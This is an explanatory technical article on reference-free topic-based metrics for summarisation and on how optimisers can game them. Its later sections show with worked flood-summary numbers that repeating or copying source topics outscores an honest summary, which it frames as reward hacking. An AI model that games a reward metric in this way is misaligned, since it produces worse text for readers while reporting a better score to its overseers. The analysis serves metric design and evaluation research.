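# Scoring generated text by the topics it covers: embedding-based coverage and precision without a reference, and how optimisers can game them

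## Why generated text is scored without a reference

Reference-free evaluation automatically scores machine-generated text using only that text and its source. The older and still more common practice, reference-based evaluation, compares the generated text with a reference, which is a sample of a good answer written by a person. In some reference-free methods, a language model lists the topics in the source and in the generated text, and a formula measures how well the two lists match.

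Multi-document summarisation means condensing several texts into one summary. Suppose a language model condenses three newspaper articles about the same flood into one paragraph. One article focuses on the rainfall, another on the evacuation, and the third on a dam that failed. Nobody has summarised the three by hand, so an editor can judge the paragraph only by comparing it with the articles. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, study the task on Multi-News, a dataset with an average of 2.7 news articles per summary, and on Multi-XScience, where the input is a set of scientific abstracts and the output is a related-work paragraph. Both datasets include human summaries, which the flood articles lack.

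### Scoring against a reference

Where a human summary exists (the "gold summary", in the field's jargon), the usual score is ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with its reference. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, surveyed summarisation papers from recent computational linguistics conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them. The simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

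Recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

Precision = shared words ÷ words in the generated text

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A repeated word counts as shared only up to the smaller of its counts in the two texts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. ROUGE-2 makes the same calculation with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

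ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, can score a sentence with the wrong meaning above a good paraphrase. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word of four, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 0.25. The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" is about something else, but it shares two words, which gives a recall of 2/4, a precision of 2/5 and a higher F1 of 0.44. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses these three sentences to show the same fault in two other word-matching metrics, BLEU and METEOR.

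Longer texts have the same problem. In *ROUGE 2.0*, Ganesan (2018) scored a terse summary of phone reviews ("Lightweight phone. Bright screen. Screen is very clear.") against a 13-word reference that makes the same points, and ROUGE-1 gave an F1 of 0.571. The score was low partly because the reference uses "display" where the summary uses "screen". Ganesan added a synonym dictionary and a variant called ROUGE-Topic, which compares only words from chosen parts of speech. With nouns and adjectives as the topics, synonyms allowed and repetitions removed, the terse summary scored 1.000. A wordy summary that covered the same points also had a recall of 1.000, but its precision was 0.455 because of its extra content. ROUGE-Topic is an early form of topic matching, but it still needs a human summary to match against.

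BERTScore replaces each word with a vector that a neural language model computes from the word and its context. It pairs each vector with the most similar vector in the other text and uses the averages of these similarities in place of exact-match recall and precision.

That helps with paraphrase. It does nothing for the editor, who has no reference to feed into it.

### Why references are missing or poor

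The most obvious reason is that references are expensive, because people have to write and check them. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in their survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, that many tasks need several references per input, since the same information can be expressed equally well in many ways. For open-ended tasks such as dialogue, it is hard to collect enough references whatever the budget.

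Good summaries of the same document can differ widely in wording. Casola's team used three datasets in which several people had summarised each document, and scored each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, found a ROUGE-1 of 0.27 out of 1 between human summaries of the same paper. Those summaries matched one another better than the language models' summaries matched them, on both ROUGE and BERTScore, so references are still informative. But even human summaries score low against each other, so a summary scoring 0.27 might be as good as anything a person would write.

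Low ceilings matter more because the ranking of systems also changes with the choice of references. Casola and colleagues drew 100 different sets of references from the same pools and ranked the same summarisation systems with each set. With one reference per document, which is all that most datasets supply, ROUGE's rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Rankings from metrics that use neural models to compare meaning were more stable.

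It is disputed whether human references are still better than machine output. In the same study, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres without knowing who or what had produced them. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence against 4.54 for the human summaries, and 4.26 against 4.22 for relevance. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) recounts a similar older finding that people clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier, specially trained models, while ROUGE ranked them the other way round. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, found that human references were more informative and faithful, and that their lead in factual reliability was wider when the checking drew on outside knowledge. It also found language models gaining ground on coherence and conciseness. These findings can be reconciled, because the machines' clearer gains are in form. For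 content, which a topic score tries to measure, a careful human summary is still worth having where one exists.

### What takes the reference's place

Without a reference, a metric needs another stand-in for quality. Entailment metrics use a model to judge whether the summary's sentences follow from the source. Question-answering metrics generate questions and test whether the source and the summary give the same answers. Pseudo-reference metrics have another language model write the missing reference, then apply an ordinary reference-based score. An LLM judge is a language model that rates a text or chooses between two. It can be prompted to apply almost any criterion, but Ito and colleagues report that slight changes to the prompt can alter its verdicts and that it tends to favour longer texts. Content-matching metrics extract facts, named entities or topics from the source and the summary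 and compare them.

Some of these methods need human ratings to train on, and others need a model at least as capable as the one being tested, which is one reason critics reject them as measures of progress.

Li and colleagues chose to score topics after first trying SummaC-Conv, an entailment metric, which sometimes gave gold summaries lower factual scores than summaries from a model that had only been prompted. Some of those machine summaries stayed close to the first paragraph of a source article. The metric rated them highly because the source supported every sentence, even though they left out most of what the other articles contained. In the flood case, a near-copy of the opening of the rainfall story would have scored very well.

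The alternative starts with a topic extractor, a language model that turns a text into topic phrases such as "evacuation" or "dam failure". A second, smaller model, called a sentence encoder, turns each phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The encoder is trained to give phrases with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. The arrows for "dam failure" and "collapse of the reservoir wall" should therefore lie close together, even though the phrases share no words.

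Cosine similarity measures that closeness by the angle between two arrows, ignoring their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice, the values rarely cover the whole range. Zhang and colleagues noticed this with the word vectors in BERTScore, and averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to find the typical score for unrelated text. A similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without that baseline for the encoder in use.

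Topic coverage is the average similarity between each source topic and the nearest topic in the summary. Topic precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and the nearest topic in the source. A paragraph only about the dam would have high precision against the dam article but poor coverage of the other two articles. A paragraph that covered all three stories but also discussed the history of hydroelectric power would lose precision. The harmonic mean of coverage and precision is topic F1, which Li's team compute for each article separately and then average.

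### From measuring to optimising

Since such a score needs no human text, a program can compute it for any output, even thousands of times during training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models, whose scores steer a language model's training, do the same job as evaluation metrics, which is to judge the quality of generated text.

However, the people who build them seldom cite each other. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cite by keywords in the title or abstract. Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. Keyword sorting is crude, but the venues of the cited papers show a similar split.

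Because of this separation, useful metrics can be overlooked. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. For English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. For translation into English, CometKiwi did clearly worse than GPT-4o. Older metrics are therefore not better in general, but it seems nobody had thought to include one in the comparison.

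An optimiser is any procedure that changes or selects text to raise a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three places where one can act: the model's weights, through training; the choice among finished outputs; and the prompt, through revised instructions or examples. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores high will also keep mistakes that score high, even if it has no information about the score's weaknesses.

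Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model writes an output, the score serves as its reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Li's team use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each input, the model writes a group of outputs. The algorithm scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four summaries with topic scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60 thus receive −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and training pushes the model towards the last summary and away from the first. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn even small differences in score into strong training signals, whether or not they reflect any difference in quality. A penalty keeps the model near a fixed copy of an earlier version. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a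 measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Best-of-n sampling generates n candidates from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method is simple and needs no extra training, but that picking the top candidate can make the results worse if the scorer is flawed. The method can only return texts that the model would sometimes have written anyway. The KL divergence between its output distribution and the model's is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi cites from earlier work. For n = 8, the number Li's team use, the bound is about 1.2. But a larger n makes rare outputs more likely to appear among the candidates. If one output in a hundred exploits a flaw in the score, a pool of eight contains such an output about 8% of the time and a pool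 of a hundred about 63% of the time.

Goodhart's law, in Gehrmann's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The measure is a proxy, a number that stands in for the quality one cares about. Gaming it means raising the number without improving that quality. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training.

The law is a tendency, and it affects some proxies more than others. Wahi gives the counterexample of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It is wrong about every text but still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy misranks the texts the optimiser moves towards.

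Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put numbers on the tendency for reward models that learn from human or machine preferences. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had shown true quality rising at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then stalling or falling while the proxy was still under optimisation. In the newer paper's idealised model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

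σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, K the KL divergence the optimiser may use, M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model no longer raises the ceiling, and the risk of overoptimisation grows. The predicted shape fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), with a 70-billion-parameter reward model playing the part of true quality.

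Topic F1 is not learned from preferences, so it has no M, and the formula cannot be used to decide when to stop optimising it. Optimising it may lead to the rise followed by a stall or a fall, but someone would have to test for that. Li and colleagues state as their key assumption that bringing a summary's topics closer to those of its sources will also improve the summary. The evidence therefore has to show whether the text gets better when the score goes up.

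## How topic coverage and topic precision are computed

Computing topic F1 takes a topic extractor, a sentence encoder and simple arithmetic. Several other groups have built scores on the same pattern with different components, and a change that looks minor in the formula can alter what the score measures.

### From texts to lists of phrases

Li and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters, to extract topics from both sources and summaries. They prompt it for a fixed number of key words or phrases, separated by commas and without explanation. The resulting list names the subjects of a text but none of the claims made about them. For one scientific document, the model returned "Automatic Text Categorization, WordNet, Vector Space Model, Rocchio Algorithm, Widrow-Hoff Algorithm".

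The extractor lists ten topics for each source article in Multi-News and five for each abstract in Multi-XScience. It lists five for each generated summary on both datasets. Li and colleagues let the source and summary counts differ because summaries are usually much shorter than their sources. The sources don't change during training, so they extract the source topics once, in advance, and store them. The extractor then runs only on new summaries, and the whole calculation takes less than two seconds per input.

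The sentence encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, which Li and colleagues chose because it is small, adds little computing time and has a good record. It embeds each phrase without the text the phrase came from, so "relief funding" gets the same embedding whether the article reports that the money has arrived or that the government has refused it.

### The matrix and the formulas

Take one source document with n topics and a summary with m topics. Their similarities form a table M with n rows and m columns. If eᵢ is the embedding of source topic i and e′ⱼ the embedding of summary topic j, the entry in row i and column j is their cosine similarity:

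Mᵢⱼ = (eᵢ · e′ⱼ) ÷ (|eᵢ| × |e′ⱼ|)

Coverage takes the highest value in each row and averages over the rows. Precision takes the highest value in each column and averages over the columns:

Coverage = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Precision = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Mᵢⱼ

Topic F1 = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

The paper's formula for precision has the index i in the sum instead of j. The sum runs over the summary's topics, as is clear from the definition in words, which Li and colleagues repeat on their conference poster.

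An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The extractor has found four topics in a newspaper article about a flood and three in a summary of it. The encoder has produced these similarities:

| Source topic | flooding in town | residents evacuated | mayor's speech | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flood damage | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| evacuation order | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
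| dam inspection | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| relief funding | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Highest in column** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | |

Coverage = (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.30) ÷ 4 = 0.575

Precision = (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.617

Topic F1 = 2 × 0.575 × 0.617 ÷ (0.575 + 0.617) = 0.595

The summary has no topic about the dam, but "dam inspection" still contributes 0.45 because it is loosely related to a phrase about flooding. The formula gives each source topic its similarity to the nearest summary topic, however low that is, so it never counts a topic as missing.

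Suppose the writer replaces the mayor's speech with a passage on the dam, and the new topic has a similarity of 0.90 to "dam inspection" and low similarities to everything else. Coverage rises to 0.688, precision to 0.817 and F1 to 0.747. The dam's contribution to coverage only doubles, from 0.45 to 0.90, even though the summary now discusses a subject it had ignored.

One summary topic can also match any number of source topics without lowering the score for any of them. "Flooding in town" is the nearest summary topic for flood damage, dam inspection and, in a tie, relief funding. All topics carry equal weight, so an article's main event counts no more than the last phrase on the extractor's list.

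### More than one source

Li and colleagues compute a separate F1 for each document and average them with equal weight, whatever the documents' lengths. A summary that scores 0.595 against the flood article above and 0.455 against a second article therefore gets 0.525.

The alternative is to merge all the source topics into one list before comparing, which changes precision but has little effect on coverage. If every article supplies the same number of topics and merging simply joins the lists, coverage of the joined list equals the average of the separate coverages. Precision changes because a summary topic needs a close match in only one article. Suppose the nearest topic to "dam failure" has a similarity of 0.90 in an article on the dam, 0.40 in one on the evacuation and 0.30 in one on the rainfall. "Dam failure" then contributes 0.90 to precision with a joined list, compared with an average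 of 0.53 with separate comparisons.

Pairwise precision therefore depends on how well the summary's topics match the sources on average, so a topic found in only one source scores poorly even if that source fully supports it. Li and colleagues want to favour shared topics because they aim for generic summaries that capture the key elements across documents. This preference makes less sense when the sources complement one another. If merging also removed duplicates, coverage would change too, because a topic that all three articles share would count once instead of three times.

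They say they chose the pairwise method because it consistently did better than merging in preliminary experiments. They report no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The F1 score for a set of documents also depends on whether coverage and precision are averaged before or after F1 is computed. If one article has coverage and precision of 0.60, and another has coverage of 0.40 and precision of 0.80, their F1 scores are 0.600 and 0.533, which average 0.567. Averaging coverage and precision first gives 0.50 and 0.70, and an F1 of 0.583. Averaging first never gives a lower result, and it partly hides imbalances within single documents. The training reward averages the separate F1 scores, but the F1 values that Li and colleagues report for whole test sets agree to within 0.001 with the harmonic mean of the averaged coverage and precision. For example, the untrained summariser on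 Multi-News has a coverage of 0.513, a precision of 0.622 and a reported F1 of 0.562. The difference between the two methods is probably small in practice, but anyone reproducing the score needs to know which method produced a given figure.

### Where the gold summaries come back in

The formulas don't use human-written (gold) summaries, but the number of source topics is based on their length. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues got the best results when the number of topics matched the number of sentences in the gold summary. They therefore used ten topics per source for Multi-News and five for Multi-XScience, the average numbers of sentences in those datasets' gold summaries.

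A program can score a summary without a reference, but the researchers used references to choose a setting of the score. The score therefore depends on references only weakly, through one number per dataset that carries no information about content. The editor with three flood articles and no gold summaries still has to guess that number or borrow it from a similar dataset.

The number of topics in each list also affects how the scores should be read. On Multi-News, ten source topics are compared with five summary topics. If the ten are all different, five phrases cannot match all of them exactly, so coverage stays below 1 even for an ideal summary. Precision has no such ceiling when a summary is compared with a single article. The untrained model's scores fit this pattern. Its precision is well above its coverage on Multi-News (0.622 against 0.513) but not on Multi-XScience (0.480 against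 0.490), where both lists have five topics. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of topics may be only part of the explanation.

### Matching sentences instead of topics

The extractor is the most resource-intensive part of the procedure, but it can be left out. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) study how well language models describe the research themes in a body of scientific papers in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*. They rebuilt the collections behind 100 published literature analyses, with a median of 492 papers each. To measure coverage, they split the papers' text and the generated descriptions into sentences and embed them all. They then find the most similar description sentence for each source sentence and average these similarities.

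This is the coverage formula with sentences in place of topic phrases, so each subject now counts in proportion to the number of sentences about it. Suppose the flood article has ten sentences, five on the damage, three on the evacuation, one on the dam and one on relief funding, and each sentence has the same highest similarity as its topic had in the table. Coverage is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.70, compared with 0.575 when the four topics count equally. The summary scores higher because it covers the subjects that fill most of the article. This weighting is useful if the article gives more space to more important subjects, but it gives the dam too little weight if that single sentence is the most important news.

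The measure also has no precision term. It measures only how much of the source has some counterpart in the output, so adding a sentence to the description can raise the score but never lower it. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez call it a scalable proxy for coverage, not a direct measure of whether one text entails another.

Coverage values fall in a narrow range. In the main experiment, models that saw only the search query and none of the papers had a median coverage of 0.408. Models that received all the papers, already sorted into groups, reached 0.447, and the descriptions by human researchers scored 0.432. The methods differ more clearly in their average rank among the seven sets of descriptions, which was 1.86 for the best method and 5.93 for the query-only method. A coverage of 0.41 does not mean that a description covers 41% of the literature.

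Here too a human-written text determines a setting, since each model had to produce as many descriptions as the original researchers had written. The equal numbers let Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez pair each generated description with exactly one human description when they compare the two sets. Unlike Topic F1, this pairing prevents a single broad description from matching several human ones.

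### Clusters as topics

*Towards Interpretable Summary Evaluation via Allocation of Contextual Embeddings* (Schaper, Lohse and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method that finds topics by grouping sentences. It embeds every sentence of the source document and clusters those whose embeddings are close together. The paper calls the source document the "reference text", which here does not mean a gold summary. Each cluster is a topic, positioned at the average of its sentences' embeddings and weighted by its share of all source sentences. The best results came with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that Li and colleagues later used.

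The summary enters word by word. The encoder gives each token, meaning a word or part of a word, an embedding that depends on its context. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between each token and each topic.
2. It converts each token's similarities into shares that add up to 1 across the topics, using the softmax function, which gives larger shares to larger values.
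3. It adds up the shares that each topic has received from all the tokens.
4. It applies softmax again, so that the topic totals also add up to 1.
5. It multiplies each topic's total by its weight and adds the products to get the score.

Topic coverage gives each source topic its own similarity, but this method divides a fixed amount of attention among the topics, so more for one means less for another. In the ten-sentence flood article, the topic weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A summary scores 0.25 if its final totals are equal across the four topics, 0.36 if they match the weights exactly, and 0.50 if everything goes to flood damage. The formula as printed therefore gives the highest score to a summary that concentrates entirely on the largest cluster, which is odd for a measure intended to show how well a summary reflects all the topics. The similarities for each topic may be more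 informative than the total. Schaper and colleagues built a tool that displays them and lets a user select a topic to see which words of the summary relate to it.

Text about the mayor's speech would lower precision in topic F1, but this method has to assign its tokens to the existing topics because it has no other category for them. Schaper and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not penalise length, and that a summary that contradicts its source can still be very similar to the topic concerned.

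### Counting matches above a threshold

An average does not show how many items have a good match. Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026), in *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, report both an average and a count. Competency questions are questions that an ontology, a formal model of the concepts in a domain, should be able to answer. The team had five language models write such questions from the same descriptions of user needs, then compared the resulting sets in pairs.

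Their mean maximum similarity applies the coverage formula to whole questions. For each question in one set, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any question in the other set, then averages the results. Set coverage is the percentage of questions whose highest similarity reaches a preset threshold, and novelty is the percentage that fall below it.

Mean maximum similarity and set coverage can rank pairs of question sets differently. For a project on music metadata, the questions from Gemini and GPT had mean maximum similarities of 0.47 and 0.54, depending on the direction, but set coverage was 0% both ways. For a tool that recommends national parks, the questions from Kimi K2 and a small Llama model had higher averages, 0.60 and 0.61, and set coverage was again 0%. For a museum project, Gemini's questions had an average similarity of 0.32 to those of the same Llama model, but 2.9% of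 them passed the threshold. The average can be moderate when many questions are loosely similar but none match closely, and it can be low even when a few do.

With a threshold of 0.5 in the flood example, the summary covers two of the four source topics, so coverage is 50%, and two of its own three topics have a match, so precision is 67%. The dam no longer contributes anything, which is easier to defend than giving it a credit of 0.45. But the result now depends on the threshold. At 0.40 the dam counts as covered and coverage is 75%, while at 0.78 the evacuation drops out and coverage falls to 25%. A sensible threshold also has to suit the similarity the encoder typically gives unrelated phrases. The count doesn't change when a similarity improves without crossing the threshold, so it would often give an optimiser no signal where an average would still show a small gain.

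Alharbi and colleagues combine the two directions by adding the matched items from both lists and dividing by the total number of items. For the flood example, this gives (2 + 2) ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.57. The longer list has more influence on this score, whereas the harmonic mean in topic F1 weights coverage and precision equally, whatever the lengths of the lists.

### Scoring against a list of reference topics

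*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses a score with nearly the same formula as topic F1 but for a different purpose. It asks models to list keywords for administrative documents and compares each list with a reference list. Experts wrote the reference keywords for 40 documents, and those for a larger collection come from a federal ministry's web portal. The reference lists average between five and six topics per document.

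Their Semantic Topic Match finds the highest similarity between each predicted topic and any reference topic, does the same for each reference topic against the predicted ones, averages each set of similarities and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. It compares lists of topics and does not evaluate a summary. A high value means that the model chose keywords close to those a person judged important. In Li and colleagues' procedure, an extractor selects the topics instead, and its list serves as the standard for the summary. A score like Semantic Topic Match could test such an extractor wherever reference topics exist.

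The two scores are not directly comparable, because Dalerci and colleagues use a German-language encoder and map cosine similarity to a range from 0 to 1. A common mapping adds 1 and divides by 2, which would raise the F1 in the flood example from 0.595 to 0.798 for the same texts.

Dalerci and colleagues average this score with Topic Adherence, for which an LLM judge decides, yes or no, whether each predicted topic matches each reference topic. The judge is told to accept synonyms and close paraphrases, resolve acronyms and use knowledge of the field, so it can recognise an abbreviation that an encoder might place far from the full name. Precision, recall and F1 then count only matches, so loosely related topics contribute nothing.

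Some models did not follow the instructions and returned several hundred topics, or whole sentences instead of keywords. F1 alone did not penalise this enough, so Dalerci and colleagues divide it by two factors. The first is the number of words in the predicted list divided by the number in the reference list, with a minimum of 1. The second is 1 when both lists have the same number of topics and grows in proportion to the difference. A list with an F1 of 0.80 that has the same number of topics as the reference but twice as many words therefore scores 0.40. Topic F1 has no comparable penalty and relies on the prompt to keep the extractor's lists short.

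## What the formulas reward by construction

A text affects its topic F1 only through the phrases the extractor draws from it. Two texts that yield the same phrases get the same score, whatever else they contain, so we can work out a good deal about which texts score well by arithmetic alone.

### What drops out

The extractor could reasonably list "evacuation order" for both "The council ordered an evacuation" and "No evacuation was ordered". If it does, the true sentence and the false one have the same coverage and the same precision against every source. An encoder has a chance of separating them only if the extractor keeps the negation in the phrase.

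Relations and figures are lost in the same way. "The mayor blamed the engineers" can yield the same topics as "The engineers blamed the mayor", and a report of a flood that killed three people can yield the same topics as a report of one that killed three hundred. The order of the topics doesn't affect the score, because neither a maximum nor an average depends on the order of a list. A bare string of phrases also scores as well as a grammatical paragraph if the extractor returns the same topics for both. During training, Li and colleagues add a separate reward for length, which would lower the score of a bare string but not of the same string padded with filler.

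Wording, however, strongly affects the score. In the flood example from the previous section, if the writer changes "flooding in town" to the source's phrase, "flood damage", the phrase's similarity to that source topic rises from 0.80 to 1.00. Topic F1 rises from 0.595 to 0.653, although the summary covers the same topics as before.

A true, readable summary whose topics are extracted in the source's words scores as high as a false or garbled one with the same topics. The formulas therefore don't push a text towards nonsense, and something else must determine which kind of summary a model writes.

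### Extra topics never lower coverage

Adding topics to a summary can raise a source topic's highest similarity but cannot lower it. In the flood summary, for example, the mayor's speech is unrelated to most of the article, and coverage is 0.575 with or without it.

The gain from a new topic also shrinks as the list grows. "Residents evacuated" gives a coverage of 0.41 on its own, but it adds only 0.09 to a list that already contains "flooding in town", because that phrase already receives partial credit for every source topic.

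A function is monotone if adding an item never lowers it, and submodular if an item never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. Coverage is both. With the number of source topics fixed, it is a facility-location function, a standard example of a submodular function. Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, writes this function as a sum of row maxima in a table whose rows are customers and whose columns are possible sites for a facility. Each customer uses the best open site, just as coverage matches each source topic to the nearest summary topic.

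Such functions are easy to increase. To choose k phrases from a fixed menu, the greedy method repeatedly adds the phrase that raises coverage most. Alexanderian proves that this reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with k phrases. At each step, adding all k phrases of the best set would close the remaining gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does no worse. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size. For the five phrases that Li and colleagues extract from a summary, this guarantees 67% of the best coverage.

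The figure is a worst case. In Alexanderian's small example, with five sites and four customers, the greedy method finds the best set of three. The proof requires non-negative similarities. Cosines can be negative, but mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 restores the guarantee for the mapped score.

Diminishing returns are arguably a virtue in a summary score. In *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, Lin and Bilmes (2011) argue that a sentence should add less once the summary already carries its information. They list the facility-location function among the suitable measures of coverage, and prove that the recall form of ROUGE is monotone and submodular too. ROUGE recall, like topic coverage, therefore never falls when a summary is padded. Their own objective adds a separate reward for diversity, and a word limit means that each sentence takes up space another could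 use.

### Why F1 does not close the gap

In topic F1, precision penalises summary topics that match the source poorly. Without the mayor's speech, the flood summary's precision would be 0.775 instead of 0.617, and its F1 would be 0.660. But a summary topic scores highest on precision when it repeats a source topic exactly, and the formula doesn't penalise repeating that topic several times.

The table compares the original flood summary with two degenerate texts. It assumes that the extractor returns exactly the phrases shown, and that "flood damage" has a similarity of 0.40 to the evacuation order, 0.45 to the dam inspection and 0.30 to the relief funding. "Dam inspection" has a similarity of at most 0.45 to any phrase in either degenerate text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two percentages obtained when only similarities of 0.5 or more count as matches.

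| Topics extracted from the summary | Coverage | Precision | Topic F1 | F1 from counted matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flooding in town, residents evacuated, mayor's speech | 0.575 | 0.617 | 0.595 | 0.571 |
| flood damage, flood damage, flood damage | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.400 |
| flood damage, evacuation order, relief funding | 0.863 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.857 |

Repeating "flood damage" three times scores a tenth of a point higher than the honest summary. The repeated text loses 0.35 on the evacuation order but gains 0.20 on flood damage by using the exact phrase, so coverage, averaged over four topics, falls by less than 0.04. Precision rises to 1. Coverage alone would have ranked the two texts correctly, so repetition scores higher because of the precision term, which was added to discourage digressions.

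Li and colleagues' prompt asks for five phrases but does not require them to differ. If it did, the extractor would have to fill the other two places, perhaps with "flooded homes" and "water damage". The repetitive text would still outscore the honest one if those two phrases had an average similarity above about 0.50 to their nearest source topics. Requiring distinct topics therefore makes the score harder to game, but still possible to game. Pairing each summary topic with a different source topic would help more, and with these numbers both texts would score 0.53.

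Copying three different source topics is harder to prevent. It scores 0.926, and requiring distinct topics, pairing or a threshold does not remove its lead. It is also harder to judge, because a good summary might contain the same phrases, but so might a sentence that denies all three, such as "There was no flood damage, no evacuation order and no relief funding".

### A raised floor and a lowered ceiling

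The repetitive text scores well because it gets partial credit for the topics it omits. If "flood damage" had zero similarity to the other three topics, its coverage would be 0.25 and its F1 0.40, but unrelated phrases rarely have zero similarity. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance only if poor coverage or poor precision gives a value near zero, which seldom happens here.

Taking the maximum raises the floor further. Suppose the similarities between unrelated phrases are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30, averaging 0.20. The best of five will average 0.27 and the best of ten 0.28. A summary on a different subject would therefore score above the average similarity of unrelated phrases, and its score would rise slowly as more topics were extracted.

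The scores of real systems are correspondingly close together. On Multi-News, the nine systems in Li and colleagues' main experiment have average coverage between 0.492 and 0.543. This narrow range makes the scores hard for people to interpret, but it doesn't hinder GRPO, which rescales them.

On Multi-News, having only five summary topics to match ten source topics limits coverage, by an amount that depends on how similar the source topics are to one another. If every pair of source topics has a similarity of 0.30, copying five of the ten gives a coverage of 0.65, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.79.

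Blending pairs of source topics scores slightly higher than copying individual topics. A vector halfway between two source topics with similarity s has a similarity of √((1 + s)/2) to each, which is 0.81 when s is 0.30. Five such vectors, each for a different pair of source topics, give a coverage, a precision and an F1 of 0.81. When the output can include only a few topics, the formulas therefore favour broad phrases such as "disaster response" over specific ones such as "evacuation order". This holds only if the encoder places the broad phrase between the specific ones, which can't be determined from the geometry alone.

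### What several documents have in common

Averaging F1 over documents favours shared topics, and this preference can be strong enough that a summary scores lower for covering what is particular to each source. Suppose three articles each have four topics, two shared by all three articles and two of their own, and any two different topics have a similarity of 0.30. The extractor returns five topics from the summary.

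One summary names both shared topics and one topic specific to each article (the rainfall, the evacuation and the dam). Against every article, its coverage is 0.825, its precision is 0.72 because two of its five topics belong to other articles, and its F1 is 0.77. Another summary repeats only the shared topics until they fill the five places. Its coverage drops to 0.65 but its precision rises to 1, which gives it a higher F1 of 0.79 even though it omits all three article-specific topics.

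For the editor with three articles about different sides of one flood, pairwise comparison narrowly favours the less complete summary, and only if exact or nearly exact repeats count as separate topics. Joining the three source lists before the comparison would reverse the order, with the fuller summary scoring 0.90 and the other 0.79.

### When a proxy is hackable

These examples fit a definition from the theory of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

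J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's average true reward and J₂ its average proxy reward. In other words, there is some way to improve on the proxy that makes the real result worse.

An example is enough to show that topic F1 meets this definition. Suppose one policy always writes the honest flood summary and another always writes "flood damage" three times. The second policy scores higher, though any reader would prefer the first.

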